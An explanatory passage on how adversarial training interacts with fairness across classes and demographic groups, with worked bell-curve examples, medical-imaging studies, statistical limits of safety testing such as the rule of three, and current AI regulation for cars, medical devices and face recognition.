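Adversarial training raised the error rate on unaltered photos most for cats, and lowered the error rate under attack least for them. Their error rate rose by 23.5 percentage points on unaltered photos, compared with 4.3 for cars, and fell by only 17.3 points under attack, compared with 65.7 for cars. A shortage of cat photos can't explain this, because the classes were the same size. The absolute increases on unaltered photos matter more here than the relative ones, because they measure the extra mistakes. In relative terms the gap didn't widen, since the error rate roughly tripled for both cats and cars.

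Adversarial training usually reduces accuracy. Xu and colleagues argue that the loss is greater for some photos than others, and not only because those photos were already difficult. They support this with a theorem about two bell curves, which is easiest to follow when each image is a single number.

Suppose a classifier sorts images into two equally common classes using one number per image. The harder class averages +2 with a standard deviation of 2, and the easier class averages −2 with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier assigns every image whose number is above a threshold to the harder class. It makes the fewest errors with a threshold of −0.34, where the two bell curves cross between their centres. If an attacker can shift any number by up to 1, the worst attack moves every number 1 closer to the other class, which in effect moves the centres to +1 and −1. The curves then cross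 at 0.24, which is the best threshold under attack.

| Error rate | Threshold −0.34 (ordinary) | Threshold 0.24 (robust) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harder class, no attack | 12.1% | 18.9% |
| Easier class, no attack | 4.8% | 1.3% |
| Harder class, under attack | 25.1% | 35.2% |
| Easier class, under attack | 25.5% | 10.8% |
| Both classes, under attack | 25.3% | 23.0% |

The easier class's images lie close together, so an attacker can push many of them across a threshold that is near them. Moving the threshold away reduces the total number of errors under attack but increases errors on the harder class. In this example, the harder class has more errors even under attack. Xu and colleagues proved that the threshold also shifts away from the easier class for any number of inputs, provided that the classes differ in spread and the perturbation is small enough to leave their centres apart.

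The CIFAR-10 results match the theorem only partly. The theorem shows that adversarial training can lower accuracy on one class and raise it on another, but none of the four classes in the table became more accurate on unaltered photos, and all four became more robust. Much of the drop in accuracy on cats may therefore be part of the general loss. The pattern is common. Xu and colleagues also found it with a different network design, with photos of house numbers and with randomised smoothing, and *GF-Score* (2026) credits Benz and colleagues with finding that accuracy under attack differed by over 30 points between classes.

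### From cats and cars to groups of people

A class is one of the answers the network can give, whereas a demographic group is a set of people whose images may belong to different classes. A gap between classes leads to a gap between groups only if the groups differ in what share of their images are difficult, or in how difficult those images are. Suppose 40% of one group's images and 20% of another's are as hard as cats, and the rest are as easy as cars. Adversarial training would then raise the first group's error by 12.0 points and the second's by 8.1. The gap between the groups would grow by about 4 points, far less than the 19 points between cats and cars.

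Unequal accuracy across classes can still harm patients. If the harder class in the two-curve example were "disease", adversarial training would raise the share of missed cases on unaltered scans from 12.1% to 18.9% and lower the share of false alarms from 4.8% to 1.3%. Groups in which the disease is common would have the most additional missed cases, even if the network treated any two equally ill patients alike. Xu and colleagues similarly point out that a road-sign recogniser can be accurate on average but unsafe because it is inaccurate on a few signs.

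Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, tested adversarial training on groups of people, but with income records rather than images. Their models used 45,222 records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and were not given the person's sex. The attack could change six numerical fields, such as age and weekly hours. The table compares a simple weighted sum with a small neural network. "Accuracy" is the average of two shares, the share of high earners classified correctly and the share of low earners classified correctly, so guessing gives 50%.

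| Model and training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Gap in predictions of high income | The same gap under attack | Gap in high earners found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted sum, ordinary | 76.5% | 64.1% | 19.0 points | 23.9 points | 12.2 points |
| Weighted sum, adversarial | 74.0% | 71.9% | 18.5 points | 19.2 points | 17.3 points |
| Network, ordinary | 78.3% | 62.8% | 18.6 points | 24.2 points | 8.0 points |
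| Network, adversarial | 77.5% | 74.2% | 18.3 points | 18.9 points | 8.7 points |

In every case, the models predicted a high income for a larger share of men than of women. Adversarial training hardly changed this gap on unaltered records, and it prevented most of the increase that the attack caused in the ordinary models. By this measure, adversarial training was good for fairness.

The last column shows how much more often the model correctly identified high-earning men than high-earning women. The result is less encouraging, because this gap grew by about five points for the weighted sum. The growth could be chance, since the gap varied by four to five points across only three runs. But Rivas and Frank cite an earlier study by Sooksatra and colleagues in which adversarial training also increased a measure of unfairness on the same kind of records. Rivas and Frank's own training was fairly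 mild, since its attack could change each field by at most 0.10 despite a stated limit of 0.3. Stronger training might change the gaps more.

### Why fairness training can make attacks easier

The two-curve example also shows that fairness and robustness can require opposite changes to a network. At the ordinary threshold of −0.34, the classifier gets 12.1% of the harder class wrong and 4.8% of the easier class. Making these rates equal requires moving the threshold towards the easier class, to −0.67, where it is 1.33 standard deviations from each centre and both error rates are 9.1%. But the best threshold under attack is 0.24, which requires moving it in the opposite direction.

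*Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (Tran, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) proves that this ordering holds for two such curves over a range of spreads and attack sizes. Under an attack of size 1, the fair threshold raises the easier class's error from 25.5% to 36.9% and lowers the harder class's from 25.1% to 20.2%. The average error rises from 25.3% to 28.6%.

They attribute the result to the average distance to the decision boundary, which they prove is smallest at the fair threshold. In this example, though, the average distance falls only from 2.14 to 2.13, too little to account for the extra errors. The number of images within the attacker's reach matters more, and the fair threshold is closer to where the easier class's images are most concentrated.

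Tran and colleagues trained networks on UTKFace photos to predict ethnicity or age bracket, adding a penalty to the training loss for every group whose loss differed from the overall loss. A heavier penalty made the groups' accuracy more equal, but it also increased errors on unaltered photos and made the networks easier to attack. In the ethnicity task, the penalty increased by up to 9% the share of photos that the network classified correctly before the attack but incorrectly after it.

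This result is limited evidence for several reasons. The main attack took a single step, and a stronger one might produce a larger or smaller difference. Tran and colleagues also estimated the distance to the boundary from the gap between the network's two highest softmax scores, which can shrink simply because the network is less confident. And as in the theorem, the groups appear to have been the classes themselves. When a network distinguishes group A from group B, moving the boundary away from A's examples must bring it closer to B's. That trade-off doesn't apply to a network that detects pneumonia in men and women, because better data on one sex can reduce the network's errors without moving the boundary closer to anybody else.

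The conflict also affects people when the developer equalises errors by moving a threshold. Suppose a bank's face check wrongly rejects too many genuine users from one group, and the bank lowers the match threshold for that group. Those users can then log in more easily, but they face a higher risk of fraud because impostors who target them also need a lower score.

*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) cites the results of Xu and Tran as evidence that fairness and robustness undermine each other. The paper deliberately collects only harmful interactions, so it shows that conflicts occur but not how often. It also reports a different mechanism, in which methods that give an underrepresented group more influence on training make that group easier to attack.

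Tran and colleagues suggest a partial remedy, a loss that stops growing once an answer is wrong:

L = min(1, max(0, 1 − y × f(x)))

Let y be +1 or −1 and f(x) be the network's score, which should have the same sign as y. With a common loss, ln(1 + e^(−y × f(x))), a score of 1 in the wrong direction gives a loss of 1.3 and a score of 10 gives a loss of 10, so a few badly misclassified people can move the boundary a long way. The capped loss is 1 in both cases, and it reduced errors under attack in tests. The formula also implies a disadvantage for misclassified people, whose loss is 1 whether their scores are slightly or badly wrong. A small change to the weights that moves those scores closer to the right answer therefore doesn't reduce the loss.

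### Race as a shortcut in medical scans

A diagnostic network could use a patient's race as a shortcut, the way the pneumonia network used the hospital, but only if it can detect race from a scan. Radiologists generally believe people can't do this. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that networks can. Networks trained to predict patients' self-reported race had AUCs of 0.91–0.99 for chest X-rays, 0.87–0.96 for chest CT and 0.81 for mammograms. They also did well on scans from hospitals that had not supplied training images.

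Age, sex, disease and body build don't account for this. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, the recorded diseases gave at most 0.61, and a model that combined all four factors reached only 0.65. Adding noise to the images still left an AUC of 0.74 to 0.80. A ninth of the image was usually enough to predict race, so the cue wasn't confined to one place, and developers can't crop it out of an X-ray as Winkler and colleagues cropped the ink from the photos of moles.

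Heart ultrasound may be different. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks could predict age and sex from ultrasound videos at several institutions, but predicted race less accurately and did worse at new institutions. Its experiments suggest the networks inferred race from other traits that happen to differ between racial groups in large datasets.

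Detecting race does no harm by itself, but it lets a network adjust its diagnosis to each group's disease rate in the training data. Suppose 30% of group A and 10% of group B have a disease at the first hospital, and a certain shadow on the lung is three times as common in sick patients as in healthy ones. For a patient with the shadow, the chance of disease is 56% in group A and 25% in group B. If the network flags patients whose chance of disease is above 50%, it flags the patient from group A and clears the one from group B, although their lungs look the same. At a second hospital, where 20% of both groups have the disease, the chance is 43% for both patients, so the adjustment that improved the network's accuracy at the first hospital makes its scores less accurate.

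### Why fairness may not transfer to another hospital

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on five other collections from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. They measured how much the rate of missed disease differed between groups. On the Boston data, the gap between age groups was up to 30 percentage points. Networks whose internal representations contained more information about a patient's age, race or sex tended to have larger gaps, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.82.

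Fairness training worked well as long as the data came from Boston. When detecting enlarged hearts, ordinary networks had a 20-point gap in the rate of missed cases between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Some methods closed this gap with a similar AUC, but they had other drawbacks. For the label "no finding", networks with smaller gaps in missed disease had less equal calibration across groups, as expected from the proof by Kleinberg and colleagues. They also had lower average precision, meaning their positive answers were less reliable.

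A network's accuracy on X-rays from Boston predicted its overall accuracy on X-rays from elsewhere fairly well, but its fairness in Boston often didn't predict its fairness elsewhere. Yang and colleagues examined 16 combinations of a medical finding and a demographic attribute. In five of them, networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more the relationship was only weakly positive. In the other eight the positive relationship was stronger, with a correlation of 0.98 for fluid around the lungs and age.

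A network trained on X-rays from California misclassified sick women and sick men as healthy at nearly the same rate there. On X-rays from Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women but only 0.8 for men, creating a gap of 3.2 points. Nobody could have corrected this gap during training, because it didn't exist in the Californian data.

Across 42 tests, Yang and colleagues found that choosing the network that revealed least about patients' demographics gave smaller gaps at new sites than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. This rule has exceptions. For example, sex affects the risk of breast cancer, so removing all information about it could make a diagnosis worse.

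A more recent study casts doubt on demographic information as a warning sign. Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, trained several small classifiers on the outputs of one large pre-trained network to recognise eight findings. Among the layer combinations they compared, the classifier that used the network's early layers contained the least information about race (AUCs of 0.86 to 0.88 for predicting it) but had the largest gaps between groups. Classifiers that included later layers contained more information about race (AUCs of 0.94 to 0.95) and had smaller gaps.

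The two studies can both be right because they measured different gaps. Gupta and colleagues compared AUCs, which depend only on how well the network ranks patients within each group. If a network lowers every Black patient's score by 0.1 because of a shortcut, the ranking and AUC among Black patients stay the same, but more of them fall below the alarm threshold. Of the two studies' measures, only Yang and colleagues' would detect this. The later study also used a single collection of X-rays, and even the early layers of its network encoded a good deal of information about race. Its results still give hospitals a good reason to measure missed disease in each group directly, rather than infer fairness from what a network encodes.

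### What the combined methods cost, and who pays

Xu and colleagues proposed fair robust learning to reduce the gaps in error between classes that adversarial training leaves. The method starts with an adversarially trained network and repeatedly measures each class's error on held-out photos. If a class's error exceeds the average by more than a permitted amount, the method gives that class's errors more weight in the next round of training. It can also use a larger perturbation limit for a class that is still easy to attack. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 with a permitted difference of five points.

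| Method | Average error | Worst class's error | Average error under attack | Worst class's error under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial training alone | 15.5% | 33.8% | 56.4% | 82.7% |
| With new weights | 16.0% | 22.5% | 57.6% | 73.3% |
| With new weights and limits | 17.0% | 26.8% | 52.7% | 69.5% |

With both adjustments, the worst class improved by 7.0 points on unaltered photos, but the average error of the other nine classes rose from 13.5% to 15.9%. Helping the worst class doesn't always hurt the others. On the photos of house numbers, the same method lowered the average error from 9.4% to 7.7% and the worst class's from 19.8% to 12.8%. In CIFAR-10, however, the attack still succeeded on more than two thirds of the worst class. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) describes a newer method that calculates the class weights from a formula, but it too aims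 at equality between classes.

Rivas and Frank combined adversarial training with a limit on the difference between men's and women's average scores. At a middle setting of the limit, the gap between how often the models under attack predicted high income for men and for women fell by about half, to 9.2 points for the weighted sum and 9.6 for the network. Their accuracy under attack was 4.6 and 3.1 points lower, respectively, than with adversarial training alone, but still higher than with ordinary training. At the strictest setting, the gap for the weighted sum almost disappeared, but its accuracy fell to 59.0%.

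The limit also reversed which group was at a disadvantage. On unaltered records, the adversarially trained network had identified high-earning men more often than high-earning women by 8.7 percentage points. With the limit, it identified the women more often by the same margin. Equal rates of positive answers would be an even worse target in a clinic. Suppose half the people in each of two groups are sick. A network that flags 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy in one group, and 50% of both in the other, flags half of each group, even though its answers for the second group are no better than chance.

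Worst-group training, which Sagawa and colleagues proposed in 2020 under the name GroupDRO, ignores the average and tries to lower the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

min over θ of the largest, across groups g, of E [ L(θ, x, y) for members of g ]

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 sick patients, 900 belong to a majority and 100 to a minority. One network misses 4% of the majority and 30% of the minority, or 66 patients in total. Another misses 8% and 12%, or 84 in total. If the loss tracks missed cases, ordinary training favors the first network and worst-group training favors the second, which finds 18 more minority patients but misses 36 more from the majority. People may disagree about whether that tradeoff is acceptable, but a hospital should know that it is making it.

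In Yang and colleagues' tests, worst-group training was among the methods that closed the age gap in Boston without much loss of AUC. A different method, DANN, kept gaps smallest at new sites. It trains a second network to predict a patient's group from the first network's internal representations, and trains the first network to make those predictions fail.

Chai and Wang (2023), in *To Be Robust and to Be Fair*, argue that robustness and fairness can support each other. They consider an attacker whose goal is to widen the gap between groups. On photos of celebrities, a network found positive cases among younger and older people at rates only 0.03 apart. A perturbation of up to 0.1 raised the difference to 0.86. (If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about three times the usual limit of 8/255.)

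An attack on fairness raises scores in the group that already gets more positive answers and lowers them in the other group. An ordinary attack on accuracy also lowers the scores of disadvantaged people who should get a positive answer, and raises those of advantaged people who should get a negative one. Training against ordinary attacks therefore protects these people from both kinds of attack. For everyone else, the two attacks push scores in opposite directions, and Chai and Wang rely on a mathematical limit on how far a score can move. Part of that limit grows with the square root of the number of inputs, so it may be too loose to guarantee anything for images, which have many inputs.

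Chai and Wang's argument doesn't contradict Tran and colleagues' results, despite the papers' titles. Tran and colleagues made error rates more equal on unaltered photos and then counted all errors under attack. Chai and Wang are concerned with the gap between groups under attack. A network can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other.

Two methods from 2026 aim to make diagnosis fairer without lowering accuracy, although neither is mainly a defence against attacks. *Stride-Net* (Rashid, Imam and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to use the parts of a chest X-ray most relevant to the diagnosis while hiding the patient's race or sex. Its fairness measure is the lowest group's rate of correct "positive" or "negative" answers divided by the highest group's, so 1 means equality. The table compares Stride-Net with ResNet-18, a standard network.

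| X-ray collection and groups | ResNet-18 | Stride-Net |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boston, by race | 0.680 | 0.870 |
| Stanford, by race | 0.480 | 0.803 |
| Boston, by race and sex together | 0.685 | 0.705 |
| Stanford, by race and sex together | 0.460 | 0.466 |

Overall accuracy rose slightly in all four cases. The large gains by race nearly vanish when the groups combine race and sex, so Black women, for example, may benefit little. Some of the gain by race may come from the network design. An unmodified vision transformer, the type of network Stride-Net builds on, already scored 0.767 on the Boston images and 0.751 on the Stanford ones. Each network was tested on images from the same collection it was trained on, so these tests don't show whether it would remain as fair at another hospital.

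*FairGen* (2026) adds artificial scans to the training data. On chest X-rays, an ordinary network had an AUC of 0.76 for women and 0.71 for men, and the added images raised the men's figure to 0.74. The gain is small, but patients have the least reason to object to this kind of fairness because it came mainly from improving results for men, the group with the lower AUC.

Methods that balance results between demographic groups usually require a group label for each person in the training data. Cresswell points out that collecting and storing details such as race exposes people to greater harm if the data leak. Fairness training may also put small groups at risk, because it can make a network memorise more about their members, which makes it easier for an outsider to work out whose records the developer used.

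## How much testing shows that a system is robust and fair

Before a bank, a hospital or a road authority relies on a neural network, somebody has to judge whether it will fail rarely enough. Engineers call justified confidence in such a judgement "assurance". It requires a claim about future failures, a description of the conditions the claim covers, and evidence from those conditions. "Our face check is 99.99% secure" is too vague because it doesn't specify who is trying to get in or how. A testable version would be that the check accepts fewer than 1 in 10,000 strangers of the user's own sex and age who show their own face to the phone's camera indoors. The stated conditions make it clear that this claim doesn't cover masks.

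### What a test without failures proves

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that all n trials succeed is (1 − p)^n. To find the failure rate at which this chance is only 5%, take logarithms:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three: if n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

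Showing a false match rate under 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 comparisons without a false match. Showing this for each demographic group takes that many comparisons per group, or 240,000 for eight groups. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that certifies login technology, had sections on the rule in its draft test requirements by 2017, according to the revision history in the Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements v4.1* (2025).

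A good product can easily fail a test that allows no false matches. If its true false match rate is 1 in 100,000 in every group, a tenth of the limit, it has a 74% chance of completing one group's 30,000 comparisons without a false match, but only a 9% chance of doing so in all eight groups. A larger test can allow a few false matches and still provide equally strong evidence. With 63,000 comparisons per group and up to two false matches allowed in each, the same product passes in all eight groups 81% of the time.

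A test can include many comparisons that aren't independent of one another. Pairing 246 volunteers gives 30,135 comparisons, but each volunteer appears in 245 of them, so one person whose face the network confuses with many others can distort the result. For the same number of fully independent comparisons, a laboratory would need about 60,000 people and could use each only once. Testers often estimate the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the volunteers at random many times and checking how much the error rate varies. That doesn't work if the test found no false matches, because every redraw will also have none.

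### How far a car would have to drive

Deaths on the road are much rarer than false matches. *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) examined whether test driving could establish that automated cars are safe. At the time, US roads had about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, automated cars would have to drive about 270 million miles without a death to show that their death rate is lower. A hundred test cars averaging 25 mph day and night would take more than 12 years to drive that far.

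Showing a modest improvement takes far longer. If the cars' death rate were 20% below that of human drivers, they would have to drive about 5 billion miles, with about 43 deaths, for the difference to exceed the statistical uncertainty at 95% confidence. That would take the same hundred cars more than two centuries. Kalra and Paddock estimated that showing reliability in terms of deaths and injuries takes hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, and concluded that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence before cars go on sale.

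Waymo has since passed 200 million driverless miles, but even with no deaths, that would fall short of the 270 million needed. The company has also changed its software along the way, so not all of those miles test the current version. A claim about a particular condition needs even more driving. If 1% of miles are foggy, collecting 270 million miles in fog takes 27 billion miles in total.

Testing takes fewer miles if it counts events that are more common than deaths. This is why Waymo's team could find a clear difference in serious-injury crashes after only 56.7 million miles. But a system that avoids most ordinary crashes could still handle some rare, deadly situation badly, so a low injury rate doesn't guarantee a low death rate.

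Another objection to the mileage estimates is that they treat the car as a complete unknown. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, argues that nobody would develop a vehicle without precautions that justify some confidence before it drives. The useful question is then how much test driving adds to that confidence. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a car has a tenth of the human death rate, and think there is a 10% chance that it has twice the human rate. After 50 million miles without a death, the chance that it has the higher rate falls to about 4%. If they had initially given each possibility a 50% chance, it would still be 26%. The post accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove this way, because the result depends heavily on how well the engineers can justify their initial confidence.

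### How many patients a diagnostic test needs

In medicine, the number of sick patients limits how much a test can show. By the rule of three, showing that software misses fewer than 1% of cancers requires testing it on 300 cancers without a miss. Real screening software misses far more, and Google's mammography software found 54.1% of cancers in the British study. Measuring a rate like that to within five percentage points takes about 380 cancers. The Swiss screening data had 130 cancers in 22,673 mammograms. At that rate, a hospital would need about 66,000 mammograms from each group of women it wanted to check, so a test that is large enough to measure an average can be much too small to compare groups.

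### Why the rule doesn't apply to attackers

The rule of three assumes that tested and future inputs are drawn at random from the same pool, but an attacker searches that pool for inputs that fail.

Suppose an attacker can raise or lower each of the 150,528 values in a photo by one brightness step, or leave it alone. The attacker can then make about 10^71,820 versions of the photo. If the network misclassifies one version in a billion, a test of 30,000 random versions has a 0.003% chance of finding a failure. Yet more than 10^71,800 versions fool the network, and an attacker who can calculate the gradient may find one in a few steps.

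Testers can still apply the rule to a fixed attack. If an attack fails on all of 300 test images, it probably works on fewer than 1% of similar images. That result doesn't carry over to a different attack or to the same attack with more steps. A certificate covers every attack whose changes stay within its mathematical limit. Beyond that limit, the evidence has to come from skilled people trying to break the system.

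### What current rules require

Few of the current rules set a number that a system must meet.

| Rules | Set a number? | Name a test? | Cover deliberate changes to the input? | Ask for results by group? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No | No | Yes, including adversarial examples | Where appropriate, in the instructions for use |
| ISO standards for road vehicles (21448 and PAS 8800) | No general pass mark | No single test | Mainly left to a separate security standard | Outside their stated scope |
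| US draft guidance on AI medical devices | No | No single test | Yes, as a security risk | Yes |
| US digital identity guidelines | Yes | Yes | Yes, for fakes and injected video | Yes |

*Article 15*, in the European Commission's text of the AI Act, requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and their security must include, where appropriate, measures against adversarial examples. The article doesn't define an appropriate level, but it requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify shortcomings in these provisions and try to connect the legal terms with machine learning research.

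The Act addresses bias mainly by regulating data. *Article 10*, also in the European Commission's text, requires developers to examine their data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and to use data with suitable statistical properties for the groups concerned. It doesn't require equal error rates, and a network trained on balanced data can still have unequal ones. A new provision, Article 4a, makes it easier to check for bias by letting developers process sensitive data, such as race, to detect and correct it. They may do this only if it is strictly necessary and other data won't do, and they must delete the data afterwards, according to the official text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

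None of these high-risk requirements applies yet. They take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as police face searches, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I (European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*). Legislators postponed them partly so that technical standards would be ready first, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an Annex III system already on the market by 2 December 2027 is covered only if its developer later modifies it substantially, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

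The Act also treats the three uses differently. Medical devices are among the Annex I products, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus*, so Articles 10 and 15 will apply to many diagnostic networks. However, by August 2027 the Commission must specify where the Act's requirements can be reduced because existing product law already gives equal protection. Unlocking a phone and logging in to a bank fall outside the high-risk category, according to the European Commission's *Biometrics*. Cars are mostly exempt from the Act, but *Article 109*, as published by the European Commission, requires the EU to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes future vehicle approval rules for AI safety components.

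### Safety cases for cars

Two international standards deal with the perception failures that matter most in cars. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a camera works as designed but can't detect a truck against low sun. It calls for manufacturers to set acceptance criteria and justify them. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers dangerous behaviour caused by AI components. According to ISO's summary, it describes properties that a manufacturer can use to argue convincingly that the remaining risk is reasonable, but it doesn't cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail.

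On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless cars (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules rely on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the car poses no unreasonable risk. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists simulation, track tests and road tests among the required evidence, followed by monitoring once the cars are in use. The simulations must meet credibility criteria, and manufacturers need an audited safety management system (UN News, 2026).

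Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that the January draft sets no single performance figure for a car to meet. This is a sensible response to the mileage problem, because nobody could check a death rate before launch, but it also means that two regulators could disagree about the same safety case. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the rules as a beginning but not as "the definitive validation of this technology".

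### American guidance on devices and faces

In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration published draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices. It recommends that developers report performance by patient characteristics such as sex, age and race, with confidence intervals. It also lists inputs altered to deceive a model as a security risk. It sets no minimum accuracy and isn't legally binding. The confidence intervals are useful because they show when a result is based on too few patients to be precise. If a model misses none of 30 sick patients from one group, the test shows only that its miss rate for that group is below about 10%.

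The digital identity guidelines are far more specific. For checking a new applicant's face against an identity document, NIST keeps the limit of 1 in 10,000 false matches that it sets for logins, and also requires a false non-match rate of 1 in 100 or better. No group defined by sex, age or skin tone may do more than 25% worse than the overall population, and the system must use the same threshold for everyone. Independent testers must check the algorithms periodically, and the company has to publish the results. (By contrast, the contents list of FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements v4.0.1* (2024) marks evaluation across demographic groups as optional.)

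The 25% limit is very strict for false matches. In the earlier bell-curve example, it would allow strangers in one group to score only about 0.06 standard deviations above average. Among the ten best algorithms in March 2025, the false match rate for women averaged 4.6 times the rate for men. If half the comparisons involved women, a product with that ratio would fail because its false match rate for women would be 64% above the overall rate.

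Such a small gap is also hard to measure. The guidelines apply the 25% limit to measured rates, which vary by chance. Suppose the true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 in all eight groups, and a laboratory makes 30,000 comparisons in each. It should expect three false matches per group, and a fourth puts a group over the limit. Each group then has a 35% chance of failing, and the product fails about 97% of the time even though its true rates are equal. A group with twice the permitted overall rate passes 15% of the time. Reducing the chance of a wrongful failure to 5% per group takes about 430,000 comparisons per group, enough to produce 43 false matches. The example of the car that is 20% safer than a human driver required the same number of failures, because both tests must detect a gap of the same relative size.

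NIST requires face systems to check for fakes and limits the share of impostor attacks they accept to 7%. The limit is mandatory when a company enrols someone remotely and recommended for later logins. By the rule of three, 43 failed attacks in a row are enough to show a rate below 7%, but only for attacks like the ones tested. An attacker with a 7% chance of success on each of ten independent attempts would get in 52% of the time. NIST therefore requires users to have a physical device as well as a matching face at login. After at most ten consecutive failures, the system must also delay each new attempt.

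### Numbers or procedures

With a fixed number, buyers and regulators have something to check, and the vendor can't decide for itself what is good enough. The number can still be revised. According to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*, NIST tightened its false match limit from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 because the technology had improved. Under Article 15, by contrast, a developer can argue that whatever level it has reached is "appropriate", at least until there are standards to compare it with.

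But a numerical limit covers only what the test measures, and developers have a reason to improve that quantity even if others get worse. A limit on pedestrians missed in single camera frames would be easy to enforce, but it would ignore how dangerous each miss was, as any plain count of missed objects does. Deaths are the right thing to limit, but measuring them would take years of driving.

Requirements on how a company designs and tests its product can help catch problems that no affordable test would reveal. A reviewer who asked Uber to justify its design could have found both flaws in the Tempe car's software, the discarded tracking history and the one-second delay, without a road test. But the developer writes the argument and selects the evidence, so this approach works only if the reviewer has the expertise and authority to reject the argument.

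Numerical requirements seem the better choice for false matches between strangers, which are common enough to count in a laboratory. For fatal crashes, regulators have little choice but to examine the design before launch and count failures afterwards. Testing against attacks requires people who try to break the system, and a rule could specify how long they must try and what access they get. NIST already recommends that identity services periodically employ independent testers to attack their fraud defences, but doesn't set a minimum effort.
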